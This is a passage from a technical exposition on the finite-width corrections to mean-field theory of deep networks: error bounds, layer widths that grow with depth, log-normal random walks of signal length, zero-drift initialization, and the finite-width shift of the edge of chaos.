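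Long and Sedghi's convergence proof, which uses induction over layers, has a similar problem. To guarantee a tolerance ε in one layer, the proof needs a tolerance of at most ε/2 in the layer before, and often less. Over 100 layers, this divides the tolerance by at least 2⁹⁹, or about 10³⁰. The theorem still holds because it concerns a fixed depth and unlimited width, but any specific width calculated from the proof to guarantee a given tolerance would be extremely large.

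### Why the worst-case factor misleads

In the erf network with σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.1, the Lipschitz constant is 2/√π, the slope of erf at zero, so β = 8/π ≈ 2.55. Over 20 layers this factor compounds to about 1.3·10⁸. At width 1000, all 20 sampling errors stay below t = 0.13 with 99% probability. The recursion then bounds the error by 0.13 in layer 2, 0.46 in layer 3 and 1.29 in layer 4. But Q always lies between 0.1 and 2.1, and the steady length is 1.046, so the error cannot exceed 1.05 anyway, and the bound gives no information from the fourth layer on.

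At the steady length, each layer multiplies a small error by 0.36, the slope of the length map there. Over 20 layers the error shrinks to about 10⁻⁹ of its original size, whereas the worst-case factor would enlarge it by eight orders of magnitude.

The factor 8/π is correct for very short vectors, since the slope of F at q = 0 is exactly 8/π. At the steady length, saturation lowers the slope to 0.36. The worst-case recursion uses 8/π in every layer, although the bias variance alone keeps Q at 0.1 or more.

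### Errors stay bounded near a stable length

A better bound uses the slope of F where the network actually is. Suppose an input starts at the steady length q*, and that the slope of F is at most λ < 1 for all lengths within r of q*. As long as Q stays in this range, the next layer obeys

|Qˡ⁺¹ − q*| ≤ λ|Qˡ − q*| + t.

If t ≤ (1 − λ)r, the right-hand side is at most λr + (1 − λ)r = r, so Q is still in the range after the next layer, and by induction after every layer. The error therefore never exceeds

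r = t/(1 − λ),

whatever the depth.

In the erf example at width 1000, with 100 layers and 99% probability, t is 0.14. The slope of F falls as the length grows, so it is largest at the lower end of a range around q* = 1.046. For r = 0.28, the lower end is 0.77 and the slope there is 0.50, so t/(1 − 0.50) = 0.28, which equals r. The conditional variance therefore stays within 0.28 of q* in all 100 layers in at least 99% of random draws. Guaranteeing the same 0.28 for 20 layers with the worst-case recursion would require about 2·10¹⁷ neurons per layer.

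Solving for the width gives

N = σ_w⁴ ln(2L/δ) / (2(1 − λ)²r²),

so the width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the depth. Going from 100 layers to 10,000 raises it from 1000 to about 1,470. At width 10,000, the same bound of 0.28 holds with 99% probability for more than 10⁴⁰ layers.

The actual spread is smaller still. Near q* each layer multiplies the deviation by F′(q*) and adds an independent sampling error with some variance s². In deep layers the variance of the deviation settles where what a layer adds balances what it removes, at

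s²/(1 − F′(q*)²).

In the example, s is 0.022, so Q has a standard deviation of 0.024 in deep layers, only 7% more than a single layer produces. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, Q stays within about 0.09 of q* in all 100 layers in 99% of networks. The guaranteed bound of 0.28 is three times as large. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the actual variance of φ², accounts for a factor of 1.6. The rest comes from assuming that all errors have the same sign and that the slope is 0.50 throughout. The curvature of F shifts the average of Q by only about −0.0002.

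An input whose length does not start at q* passes through regions where the slope of the length map differs from its slope at q*. For short inputs, this makes errors grow for a few layers before they shrink. For example, an input with length 0.01 in the first layer has mean-field lengths of 0.12, 0.36, 0.65 and 0.86 in the next four layers. A small error made in layer 2 grows to 1.7 times its original size in layer 3, then falls to 1.6 times in layer 4, 0.9 times in layer 5 and 0.4 times in layer 6.

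Systematic errors are also limited in an erf network because each layer shrinks the error it receives. If σ_w² is 1% too large, each layer adds an error of about 0.009 to the length, but the steady length rises by only 0.015. In a ReLU network without biases, the same mistake compounds and makes the length 2.7 times too large after 100 layers.

How much protection a stable length gives depends on how far the slope is below 1. On the tanh edge of chaos 1 − F′(q*) is about 2q* for small q*, and φ² has a variance of about 2q*². The formula for the variance then gives q*/(2N), or, relative to the square of the length,

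1/(2Nq*).

At width 1000 and q* = 0.05, the length scatters by 10%, compared with 4.5% from one layer's error alone. At width 64 and q* = 0.02, it scatters by more than 60%, so the small-deviation approximation no longer holds. Caesar derives the same limit from how long a length takes to settle. His expansion in 1/N requires N(1 − F′) to be much larger than 1, which for tanh means q* must be much larger than 1/(2N). In his simulations at width 16, the expansion failed at small q*, where N(1 − F′) was below 3.

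### Correlations near a stable value

The correlation of two inputs also has a stable fixed point, c*, but errors in the correlation last longer than errors in length. Errors can now occur in the two lengths and in the covariance. The covariance does not influence the lengths, so the lengths settle as described above. In the erf example, an error of size x in the covariance becomes 0.92x in the next layer, and an error of size x in either length changes the next covariance by −0.20x. The 0.92 is the slope of the correlation map at c* ≈ 0.65. Because the factors for the lengths (0.36 each) and the covariance (0.92) are all below 1, errors stay bounded at every depth, and the width again needs to grow only with log L.

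If all errors in the correlation have the same sign, they add up to 1/(1 − 0.92), or about 12 times the error of one layer, compared with 1.6 times for the length. The slope also rises with c and passes 1 at c ≈ 0.84. Above this point the map enlarges errors, so the argument works only for deviations below about 0.19.

Suppose we want the correlation to stay within 0.1 of c* through 100 layers with 99% probability, ignoring errors in the lengths. The correlation map sends 0.747, the top of this range, to 0.741, so each layer's sampling error must stay below about 0.0066 to keep the correlation in range. At width 1000 the standard deviation of that error is about 0.02, so this argument works only with roughly 130,000 or more neurons per layer.

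Independent errors partly cancel, so the correlation in deep layers has a standard deviation of about 0.05 at width 1000. Keeping it within 0.1 of the mean-field value for 100 layers would take a width of about 3,000. The proof's guarantee requires a width about forty times as large because it allows for a hundred errors in a row with the same sign.

The table gives the total error after 100 layers in units of one layer's error.

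| Quantity | Factor per layer | Total if all errors have the same sign | Typical total of independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, erf example | 0.36 | 1.6 | 1.07 |
| Correlation near c*, erf example | 0.92 | 12 | 2.5 |
| ReLU length at σ_w² = 2, relative error | 1 | 100 | 10 |

### Additive and relative error

The bounds so far are on the additive error, the difference between the network's value and the mean-field value. The relative error is this difference divided by the mean-field value. The distinction matters most for small distances, as it does within a single layer.

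Take χ₁ = 0.9 and a pair of similar inputs. Mean-field theory shrinks their squared distance by a factor of 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3·10⁻⁵ over 100 layers. In nearly every wide network the actual distance is also tiny, so the additive error is tiny too, and the correlation is very close to its fixed point of 1. But one layer's error in a small distance is proportional to the distance. For a Lipschitz activation function, the recursion for small distances reads

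Dˡ⁺¹ = χ₁Dˡ(1 + ξˡ),

where ξˡ is a random number of order 1/√N. The factor χ₁ multiplies the network's value and the mean-field value alike and cancels from their ratio. Relative errors in small distances thus never shrink, in any phase. With an error of 6% per layer, which is typical for erf at width 1000, the squared distance after 100 layers is usually wrong by a factor of up to about 1.8 in either direction.

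An additive guarantee can therefore be true but too loose to be useful. For ReLU at layer 100, the theorem of Daniely and colleagues allows an error ε of about 0.01, which is more than twice the mean-field value of 1 − c. Guaranteeing 1 − c to within about 10% would take more than 600 times the width.

### Where later layers do not remove errors

For ReLU with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, every length is a fixed point, so errors do not fade. At width 1000, each layer adds a random error of 7% to the length. These errors are independent, and over a hundred layers they add up to a typical error of about 0.7 in the logarithm of the length, which follows a random walk described in the next section. With σ_w² < 2 and a positive bias variance, the length is stable and its errors stay bounded, but the network is in the ordered phase.

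On the unstable part of the GELU edge of chaos, the first sampling error is enough to move an input off its steady length, and later layers enlarge the deviation.

Small distances at the edge of chaos are the most important case. In mean-field theory, these distances stay constant from layer to layer. In a finite network, each layer multiplies them by a random factor that later layers don't correct, so the logarithm of the distance also follows a random walk.

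Larger distances at the edge do have some protection, through compression. For a smooth activation function the recursion is ε → ε − κε², with ε = 1 − c, and its slope is 1 − 2κε. Deep in the network ε is about 1/(κl), so the slope at layer l is 1 − 2/l. Multiplying these slopes from layer k to layer l shows that an additive error made in layer k shrinks by a factor of (k/l)². Over the same stretch ε itself falls by a factor of k/l. What remains of the relative error is therefore the fraction k/l. If every layer contributes an independent relative error with variance s², the total variance at layer l is

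s² Σₖ (k/l)² ≈ s² l/3,

a third of what it would be without compression. In the erf network on the edge of chaos at σ_b² = 0.1, s is about 6% at width 1000. After 100 layers the relative error of ε is then roughly 35% for two inputs that started far apart, where it would have been 60% without compression. It still grows with √l, so a fixed width cannot keep it small at every depth.

### Widths that grow from layer to layer

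Making later layers wider can keep errors small without a stable fixed point. *MLPs at the EOC* (Terjék and González-Sánchez, 2025) develops this idea for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), or fully connected networks, at the edge of chaos (EOC). It considers activation functions of the form φ(s) = as + b|s|, which include ReLU (a = b = ½) and the absolute value (a = 0, b = 1). The networks have no biases and σ_w² = 1/(a² + b²), so the length map has slope 1 everywhere.

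They give layer k the width k²m, where m is a base width. One layer's relative error is of order 1/√(k²m) = 1/(k√m). Even if all errors have the same sign, they add up to at most

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)/√m ≈ ln k/√m,

so the norm of a layer's output strays from that of the input by only a logarithm of the depth. The full bound carries a further factor that grows like the square root of the logarithm of depth times number of inputs, and it holds for all layers and all inputs of a data set simultaneously.

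The argument for angles uses the inverse distance w = 1/√((1 − c)/2). At infinite width, w grows almost linearly with depth, for ReLU by about 2/(3π) ≈ 0.21 per layer, which is equivalent to the 1/l² law for 1 − c. The map from one layer's w to the next never enlarges a difference between two values of w but hardly reduces it, so errors in w add up. Each layer adds an error proportional to w divided by the square root of the width. This error grows in proportion to the layer index k if all widths are equal, but it is the same in every layer if layer k has width k²m. With these growing widths, the total error in w grows at most linearly, as w does, so the relative error of w remains of order 1/√m up to logarithmic factors. The error of c in layer k is then of order 1/(k²√m). It shrinks with depth as fast as 1 − c does, which gives the relative guarantee that the previous discussion requires.

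They checked how the error grows in 32-layer networks with absolute-value activations, using 1000 random pairs of MNIST images and a new network for each pair. The error in w was of the same order in every layer when the widths grew as k². It grew linearly with depth when the widths grew as k, and quadratically when the widths were equal.

Terjék and González-Sánchez argue that quadratic growth in width is necessary as well as sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on which error one wants to control. Since w grows linearly, an error in w that also grows linearly leaves the relative error constant, and in their measurements widths proportional to k already achieved this. The random part of the length errors also grows slowly at such widths, because the variances 5/(km) of successive ReLU layers add up to only about (5 ln k)/m. If the depth L is known in advance, the same guarantees hold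 when every layer is L²m wide. The quadratic rule uses fewer neurons in the early layers, but layer 100 still has 10,000m of them.

Their main theorem concerns the neural tangent kernel, a matrix which contains, for each pair of inputs, the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to all weights. In very wide networks it determines how gradient descent changes the output. The kernel combines lengths, correlations and backpropagated gradients from all layers, so its error collects theirs. For inputs of norm 1, a network with one output and l layers of weights, the kernel lies within about

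l · log(l) / √m

of its infinite-width value, up to constants and further logarithms, with a probability that approaches 1 as m grows. The diagonal entries of the infinite-width kernel are equal to l, so the relative error grows only logarithmically with depth. No two inputs may be parallel. The proof also drops the usual assumption that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass, and bounds the resulting error, which is of order 1/m.

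The constants in the bound are smaller for the absolute value than for ReLU. A companion paper with the same main title, *MLPs at the EOC* (2025), finds that activation functions closer to the absolute value also give the infinite-width kernel a better spectrum. But w grows twice as fast for the absolute value as for ReLU, so 1 − c in deep layers is a quarter as large.

Earlier bounds for deep ReLU networks with layers of equal width required much wider layers. According to Terjék and González-Sánchez, a 2024 result by Xu and Zhu requires a width that grows like exp((l−1)²), which is about 10³⁵ for l = 10 layers. The result holds for all inputs of norm 1 at once, which is stronger than a guarantee for a finite data set. However, its dependence on depth comes from the proof technique and isn't evidence that real networks need such widths.

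### Letting width and depth grow together

Under these bounds, width and depth can go to infinity at different relative rates. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) let the depth L of a ReLU network go to infinity much more slowly than the width N, and the neural tangent kernel then has a deterministic limit. They contrast this with work by Hanin and Nica and by Seleznova and Kutyniok, in which L and N grow in a fixed ratio and the kernel stays random however large the network is. The two results are compatible because L/N goes to zero only in the first case.

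St-Arnaud and colleagues add that small ratios of depth to width are normal in practice. For ReLU networks, however, the ratio has to be very small before the randomness in length disappears. The relative variance of Q after L layers of width N is about e^(5L/N) − 1. With 100 layers of 10,000 neurons, the ratio is only 0.01, but the standard deviation of Q is still about 23% of its mean. At width 1000 it is about 80%, so the mean-field length no longer describes a single network well.

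## When depth approaches width: lengths as random walks

In a linear network with σ_w² = 1 or a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2, both without biases, the length map is F(q) = q, so no layer corrects the errors of earlier ones. These errors multiply, which gives a simple description of the length that is exact at any width.

### A product of independent factors

As before, write the pre-activations of layer l as √Qˡ zⱼ, where the zⱼ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. For a linear network, φ(h) = h, the exact step becomes

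Qˡ⁺¹ = Qˡ · Aˡ, with Aˡ = σ_w² · (1/N) Σⱼ zⱼ².

The numbers zⱼ have the same distribution whatever happened in earlier layers, so the factors A of different layers are independent. ReLU satisfies φ(√Q z)² = Q φ(z)², which gives the same product with φ(zⱼ)² in place of zⱼ². (For tanh the factor would depend on Q.) After L layers, the length is therefore the length in the first layer times L independent random factors. Its logarithm is

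ln Q¹ + ln A¹ + ln A² + … + ln Aᴸ,

a sum of independent steps with the same distribution, or in other words a random walk with depth as its time. Two numbers describe it: the drift, which is the average step, and the variance that each step adds.

At the usual weight variances, the factors have mean 1. For a linear network, z² has variance 2, so the average over N neurons has variance 2/N. For ReLU, 2φ(z)² has mean 1 and mean square 4 · 3/2 = 6, so its variance is 5 and the factor's variance is 5/N. Most of the difference comes from having only about half the neurons active. If exactly half were active in every layer, the variance would be 4/N, and randomness in the number of active neurons adds another 1/N.

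To get from the factor to its logarithm, write A = 1 + ε and use ln(1 + ε) ≈ ε − ε²/2. The average of ε is zero, so the average of the logarithm is minus half the variance of ε:

| | Drift per layer | Variance per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, σ_w² = 1 | −1/N | 2/N |
| ReLU, σ_w² = 2 | −5/(2N) | 5/N |

The drift is negative although the factors average 1, because a factor of 0.9 lowers the logarithm by 0.105 while a factor of 1.1 raises it by only 0.095.

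### Fifty layers at two widths

In a ReLU network with 50 layers of 1000 neurons, the drift in the log length adds up to −50 · 5/2000 = −0.125, so the typical length is e^(−0.125) ≈ 0.88 times the mean. The variance of the log length adds up to 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5. About two thirds of such networks end with a length between 0.54 and 1.46 times that at the first layer.

At width 100 the drift over the same 50 layers is −1.25, so the typical length is 0.29 of the mean. The logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.6, so two thirds of the networks have lengths between 0.06 and 1.4 times the mean. If the logarithm is Gaussian, the length is within a factor of 2 of its mean-field value in 82% of networks at width 1000 and in 25% at width 100. Lengths stay closer to the mean in a linear network of width 100, where the typical length is 0.61 of the mean and the logarithm has a standard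 deviation of 1.0.

### Why the mean stays fixed while most networks shrink

The mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, which is 1 here at every depth, as the length map predicts. In most individual networks, however, the product is less than 1.

Caesar illustrates this with a factor that is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean of the product stays at 1, but in most networks the two values occur about equally often, and each pair multiplies the length by 0.99. After 100 layers the typical product is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. Only the 31% of networks in which 1.1 occurs at least 53 times end above 1, and their larger products keep the mean at 1.

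In real networks the imbalance grows with depth. Suppose the logarithm of the length is Gaussian with mean −β/2 and variance β, as the table implies with β = 5L/N for ReLU. The length is then log-normal, with median e^(−β/2) and mean 1. Weighting each network by its length shifts the centre of the Gaussian to +β/2, so half of the mean comes from networks whose length exceeds e^(β/2). With 50 layers of 100 neurons, these networks make up 6% of the total and are more than 3.5 times as long as the mean. With 200 layers, half of the mean comes from about one network in 1,300, and the median length is 0.007.

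Someone who simulates a hundred such 200-layer networks and averages their lengths will almost always get a number far below 1, and may wrongly conclude that the mean decays. Averaging the logarithm of the length avoids this problem, because a few extreme networks hardly change that average.

### The ratio of depth to width

Each of the L layers adds a variance proportional to 1/N, so β depends on depth and width only through L/N. A network with 50 layers of 100 neurons therefore has nearly the same distribution of lengths as one with 500 layers of 1000. To keep the length of a ReLU network within a factor of 2 of its mean-field value in 95% of draws, the width must be about 40 times the depth. If the widths differ from layer to layer, the sum of 1/N over the layers replaces L/N, so a single layer of 10 neurons adds as much variance as 100 layers of 1000.

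This dependence on L/N occurs only if errors persist. When the length has a stable fixed point, as in the erf example, it stays near q* at any depth.

For equal widths and Gaussian weights, the ordinary central limit theorem makes the logarithm approximately Gaussian after many layers. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a more general result, for which depth and width go to infinity together. Their weights need not be Gaussian, only symmetric around zero with finite moments and no single value of positive probability. The logarithm of the length is then approximately Gaussian with mean −β/2 and variance β, where

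β = (3/p − 1) · Σ 1/N,

summed over the layers, apart from a small first-layer term. Here p is the probability that a neuron is active, so the coefficient is 2 for a linear network (p = 1) and 5 for ReLU (p = ½). The proven error is an upper bound that falls only as N^(−1/5) when L/N is fixed.

The coefficient 3/p − 1 comes from counting paths. The squared length of a layer is a double sum over its neurons. Pairs of different neurons contribute the square of the mean. With probability 1/N the two indices pick the same neuron, and the contribution is then 3/p times as large, because the fourth moment of a Gaussian is 3 and an active neuron has to make up for the inactive ones. One layer therefore multiplies the mean squared length by

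1 − 1/N + (3/p)/N = 1 + (3/p − 1)/N.

The k-th power of the length involves k indices, which form k(k−1)/2 pairs that can coincide. Its mean is about e^(k(k−1)β/2). In the ReLU network with 50 layers of 100 neurons, where β = 2.5, the mean length is 1, the mean squared length is 12 and the mean cubed length is about 1,800.

Hanin and Nica use a symmetry to analyze ReLU networks. Flipping the sign of all weights into a neuron does not change how likely they are, but it turns an active neuron off and an inactive one on. Each neuron is therefore active with probability ½ whatever its input. They show that one can replace the pattern of active neurons with independent coin flips when computing how strongly a network stretches a small change in its input. This stretching follows the same log-normal law with β = 5L/N, and random biases don't alter it. Gradients fluctuate in the same way, so at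 large L/N they can be tiny in one random initialization and huge in another, even at the weight variance that preserves their squared size on average.

The order of the limits matters. If the width goes to infinity at fixed depth, the logarithm goes to zero and mean-field theory is exact. If the depth goes to infinity at fixed width, the logarithm goes to −∞ and a typical signal vanishes. (The preprint by Hanin and Nica gives +∞ for the second limit, but the rate in its next formula is the mean logarithm of one factor, which is negative.) The log-normal law describes the case between these two, where depth and width both grow with L/N fixed.

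### Expanding in 1/N

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin treat finite width as a small correction in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*. To first order in 1/N, the variance of Q over random draws obeys

Var(Qˡ⁺¹) = F′(qˡ)² Var(Qˡ) + σ_w⁴ Var(φ²)/N.

The first term is the variance carried over from the previous layer, and the second is the new layer's sampling error. For linear and ReLU networks, the slope F′ is 1, so the variance relative to the squared mean grows to 2L/N and 5L/N, respectively.

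For ReLU, the exact product gives (1 + 5/N)ᴸ − 1. With 50 layers of 1000 neurons, the first-order value 5L/N is 0.25 and the exact value is 0.28. With 100 neurons per layer, they are 2.5 and 10.5, so the first-order formula is useless at that width. The variance of the logarithm adds up from layer to layer, so 5L/N remains a good estimate of it.

Including higher-order terms does not fix the expansion when L is comparable to N. Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, finds that for activation functions with at most polynomial growth, terms of order 1/Nᵏ often grow like Lᵏ. The expansion is then in powers of L/N, which Hanin calls the effective depth of a network, and all its terms matter once the depth approaches the width.

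Tanh at its critical point, σ_w² = 1 without biases, shows that the ratio also matters when the length map is curved. Its mean-field length decays as 1/(2l), and later layers reduce relative errors in it as they do for larger distances at the edge of chaos, so that the fraction k/l of an error made in layer k remains in layer l. Tanh is nearly linear for such short vectors, so each layer adds a relative variance of 2/N, and the total is

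(2/N) Σₖ (k/l)² ≈ 2l/(3N).

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin obtain the same coefficient, 2/3, from their recursion. This is smaller than ReLU's coefficient of 5, but the error still grows in proportion to depth over width.

For tanh, the fluctuations also shift the mean length. The length map is concave, so when lengths vary, their mean after a layer is less than the map gives for the mean length before it. The mean therefore falls below the mean-field value by a fraction of about l/(3N). Roberts, Yaida and Hanin cancel this growing shift by raising σ_w² from 1 to 1 + 2/(3N). For ReLU, the map is a straight line, so fluctuations don't shift the mean.

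In mean-field theory, the length in the same tanh network shrinks by a fraction 1/l in layer l. The random walk shrinks the typical length by a fraction 1/N in every layer. The mean-field decay is faster up to a depth of about N, and the random walk's is faster beyond that. At those greater depths, the typical length in Caesar's simulations falls exponentially, as e^(−l/N).

### The weight variance that preserves the typical length

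One can remove the drift by making the weights slightly larger. A change of σ_w² adds the same constant to every step of the walk, so for a linear network the condition for zero drift is

ln σ_w² + E[ln((1/N) Σⱼ zⱼ²)] = 0.

The sum of N squared standard Gaussian numbers has a chi-squared distribution, whose mean logarithm is ψ(N/2) + ln 2, where ψ is the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function). This gives

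σ_w² = (N/2) e^(−ψ(N/2)) ≈ 1 + 1/N.

For ReLU the corresponding variance is about 2e^(5/(2N)), which is 2.005 at width 1000 and 2.05 at width 100. Caesar lists five derivations of such a variance, the oldest from a 1984 paper by Cohen and Newman on products of random matrices, and notes that practitioners have not adopted it.

The correction shifts the distribution of the log length without changing its spread. In the ReLU network with 50 layers of 100 neurons, σ_w² = 2.05 brings the typical length back to 1, but the log length still has a standard deviation of 1.6 and the mean length is now 3.5. No choice of σ_w² keeps both the mean and the typical length at 1. At moderate depth, the correction is also small compared with the scatter. The total drift exceeds one standard deviation of the log length only when L/N is above 0.8 for ReLU networks and above 2 for linear networks.

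### Fixed width and unlimited depth

In *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026) take the limit of infinite depth at a fixed width for networks without biases. The activation function is leaky ReLU, which equals h for positive h and αh for negative h, with a small slope α. With probability 1, the logarithm of the norm, divided by the depth, converges to a constant called the Lyapunov exponent, a term from dynamical systems theory for a rate of exponential growth. Their second theorem states that the logarithm's deviations from the depth times this exponent, divided by the square root of the depth, become Gaussian.

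For Gaussian weights, both theorems follow from the classical ones because the steps are independent. The new case is non-Gaussian weights, where the size of a step depends on the direction of the layer's input vector, but not on its length, because leaky ReLU commutes with positive scaling. Kogler and colleagues prove that the influence of the starting direction decays exponentially with depth, so distant steps are almost independent. The argument fails for tanh, and in their tanh simulations the logarithm of the norm was not approximately Gaussian.

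It also fails for plain ReLU, because all N neurons of a layer are inactive with probability 2^(−N). The length then becomes exactly zero and stays zero in all later layers. In an infinitely deep network this eventually happens. At width 100 the probability is negligible, about 10⁻³⁰ per layer, but at width 10 it affects about 9% of networks with 100 layers.

For Gaussian weights Kogler and colleagues reduce the Lyapunov exponent to a single integral that a computer evaluates easily. They state it for the norm, so the drift of the length is twice as large. At the usual variance, σ_w² = 2/(1 + α²), this drift is approximately

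−C/(2N), with C = (5 − 2α² + 5α⁴)/(1 + α²)².

Each layer adds a relative variance of C/N, which is 5/N for ReLU (α = 0) and 2/N for a linear network (α = 1), matching the values above. The next table gives the drift per layer from their exact values for α = 0.1, where the usual variance is 1.98.

| Width | Exact drift | −C/(2N) | σ_w² for zero drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.64 | −1.22 | 10.2 |
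| 8 | −0.38 | −0.31 | 2.88 |
| 16 | −0.17 | −0.15 | 2.35 |
| 64 | −0.040 | −0.038 | 2.06 |

The 1/N formula is good to about 5% at width 64 and poor below width 10.

Kogler and colleagues propose initializing at zero drift. They tested this where the effect is largest, training leaky ReLU networks with 100 layers of 10 neurons on MNIST, a hundred times per method. At the usual variance, the drift at this width is about −0.29 per layer, so a typical length shrinks by more than twelve orders of magnitude by the output. Zero-drift networks did much better than those initialized with the methods of Glorot and Bengio or of Kaiming He and colleagues. Some networks failed to train at all, and those that trained typically reached more than 85% accuracy.

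One would expect that split, because zero drift does not remove the scatter. Over 100 layers of 10 neurons, the length still varies by a factor of a thousand or more between draws. Kogler and colleagues therefore also draw several networks and keep the one whose output norm is closest to 1. The logarithm of the norm has a standard deviation proportional to √L, so the chance that it is near zero in any one draw falls as 1/√L, and a number of draws proportional to √L is enough. On MNIST, this selection helped in the first five epochs but not later. It mattered more for networks with 60 layers of 2 neurons that had to learn a polynomial of degree 5. After 10,000 steps, the loss was 3.18 with He's initialization (about the same as for a network that always outputs zero), 0.63 with zero drift, and 0.22 with zero drift and selection. These figures cover the best 80 of 100 runs.

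The gain is smaller at more ordinary widths. Caesar trained ReLU networks of width 64 on MNIST with σ_w² = 2 and with the typical-preserving variance. Switching from the first to the second raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.0% at 32 layers. At 96 layers the accuracies were 49% and 48%, a difference within the error. For tanh networks at 96 layers, switching from σ_w² = 1 to the typical-preserving variance raised accuracy from 71% to 74%, also within the error.

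A likely reason the deep ReLU networks fail is that inputs become nearly parallel even when their lengths are correct. At 96 layers, mean-field theory predicts a correlation above 0.99 between any two inputs, and *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Jakub and Nica, 2023) shows that the angle between them shrinks even faster at finite width.

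## How finite width changes distances and moves the edge of chaos

At finite width, the logarithm of a small distance between two inputs follows a random walk, like the logarithm of the length in a ReLU network. On the mean-field edge of chaos, this walk drifts downwards, so a typical network needs slightly larger weights to keep distances constant.

### The walk of a small distance

For two nearby inputs, the exact step for the squared distance becomes

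Dˡ⁺¹ = Dˡ · σ_w² (1/N) Σⱼ φ′(hⱼ)² ηⱼ²,

where hⱼ is the first input's pre-activation at neuron j. The number ηⱼ is the difference between the two inputs' pre-activations at that neuron, divided by √D, which makes it a standard Gaussian number. Caesar takes the logarithm of this equation, so that the factors of successive layers become steps that add up. To first order in 1/N, the average step (the drift) and the variance that the walk gains per layer are

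drift = ln χ₁ + a₁/N,  variance per layer = b₁/N.

The numbers a₁ and b₁ depend on the activation function and the two variances but not on the width. At infinite width only ln χ₁ remains, and the walk becomes the mean-field recursion.

In a ReLU network, the steps of different layers are independent. With tanh or erf, a step also depends on the length of the input's vector in that layer and on the direction of the difference relative to that vector. Both change gradually from layer to layer, so successive steps are weakly correlated.

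### Why the drift is negative

The formula for a₁ needs three definitions. P(q) = E[φ′(√q z)²] is the Gaussian average in the growth factor, so that χ₁ = σ_w²P(q*). The deviation of one network's length from its steady value is x = Q − q*. The alignment r is the correlation, across the neurons of a layer, between the pre-activations of the first input and the differences. With all averages at q* and primes for derivatives with respect to q,

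a₁ = −½(3E[φ′⁴]/P² − 1) + 2q*(ln P)′·N·E[r²] + (ln P)′·N·E[x] + ½(ln P)″·N·E[x²].

The averages of r², x and x² are taken over random networks. All three averages are of order 1/N, and the factors of N cancel this dependence.

The first term comes from averaging over finitely many neurons, which also makes the length drift downward in a ReLU network. It equals −N/2 times the relative variance of one layer's squared distance.

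The second term comes from alignment. By chance, the difference vector always points slightly along or against the signal. In both cases, the differences are largest at the neurons with the largest pre-activations, where tanh and erf are flattest, so less of the difference passes to the next layer. Each layer multiplies the alignment r by F′(q*)/√χ₁ and adds a new random part of order 1/√N, so existing alignment fades within a few layers while new alignment replaces it.

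The last two terms come from the fluctuating length, and both are positive for erf. The length map is concave, so fluctuations slightly lower the average length, and shorter vectors saturate fewer neurons. A length below q* also raises the logarithm of the growth factor by more than a length equally far above q* lowers it.

For erf, all the averages have closed forms except E[φ⁴], which needs a numerical integral. On the mean-field edge of chaos at σ_b² = 0.1, where σ_w² ≈ 1.55 and q* ≈ 0.73, the terms are as follows.

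| Source | Contribution to a₁ |
|---|---|
| Averaging over N neurons | −1.74 |
| Alignment of the difference with the signal | −0.33 |
| Lower average length | +0.07 |
| Scatter of the length | +0.08 |
| Total | −1.92 |

For linear and ReLU networks, P does not depend on the length, so only the first term remains. It gives the drifts of the length walks, which are a₁ = −1 for linear networks and a₁ = −5/2 for ReLU networks.

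In the erf example, the variance coefficient b₁ is 4.3, of which 3.5 comes from a single step and the rest from correlations between steps. At width 64, the logarithm of the squared distance falls by 3.0 on average over a hundred layers, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The typical squared distance falls to 5% of its initial value, and about two thirds of networks end between 0.4% and 66% of it. At width 1000, the typical squared distance after a hundred layers is 83% of its initial value.

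### The edge of chaos at finite width

A network of width N keeps the typical distance constant when its drift is zero, which requires ln χ₁ = −a₁/N. Since a₁ is negative, χ₁ must exceed 1. Caesar calls the line where this holds the finite-width edge of chaos. At a fixed bias variance it lies at a larger weight variance than the mean-field edge, by

Δσ_w² = −a₁ / (N · ∂ ln χ₁/∂σ_w²).

The shift is larger than a₁ alone would imply because the derivative in the denominator is small. Larger weights amplify every difference, but they also lengthen the vectors, which pushes more neurons into the flat parts of the activation function. In the erf example, the amplification contributes 0.64 to the derivative and the lengthening contributes −0.35. The resulting derivative of 0.30 gives a shift of about 6.5/N, or 0.10 at width 64. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, the mean-field edge is at σ_w² = 1.76 and the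 shift is 7.9/N.

Networks well inside the mean-field chaotic phase can also change phase at small widths. The erf network with σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.1 has ln χ₁ = 0.11 and a₁ ≈ −2.2, so its drift is zero at a width of about 20. In narrower networks, a typical small distance shrinks.

The formula for the shift fails at the end of the tanh line where the bias variance is zero. There ln χ₁ grows only as (σ_w² − 1)²/3, so its derivative vanishes at σ_w² = 1. Solving ln χ₁ = −a₁/N directly gives a shift of order 1/√N. For tanh networks without biases, Caesar obtains a critical σ_w² of 1.31 at width 64 and 1.13 at width 256, compared with 1 in mean-field theory.

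### Range of validity and simulation checks

The derivation assumes that the length and the alignment stop depending on their values in earlier layers before their fluctuations accumulate, so N(1 − F′) must be much larger than 1. ReLU at σ_w² = 2 has F′ = 1, which violates this condition, but its result still holds because the length does not affect how its distances grow.

Caesar tested the drift with the exact simulation that needs no weight matrices, using 800 to 6000 tanh networks of 2000 layers for each setting along the mean-field edge. For steady lengths from 0.02 to 1, the measured drift agreed with a₁/N to within about 1% at width 256 and 2% at width 64. For erf at width 800, it agreed to better than 1%. The formula was much less accurate at width 16 and q* = 0.02, where N(1 − F′) is only 0.6. It gives a₁ = −1.02 there, while the simulation gave −0.64. At width 16 with q* of 0.15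 or more, the error was at most 3%.

The variance was harder to predict. At widths of 64 or more, it was within 4% of b₁/N when q* was at least 0.05, but 7 to 11% below b₁/N when q* was 0.02.

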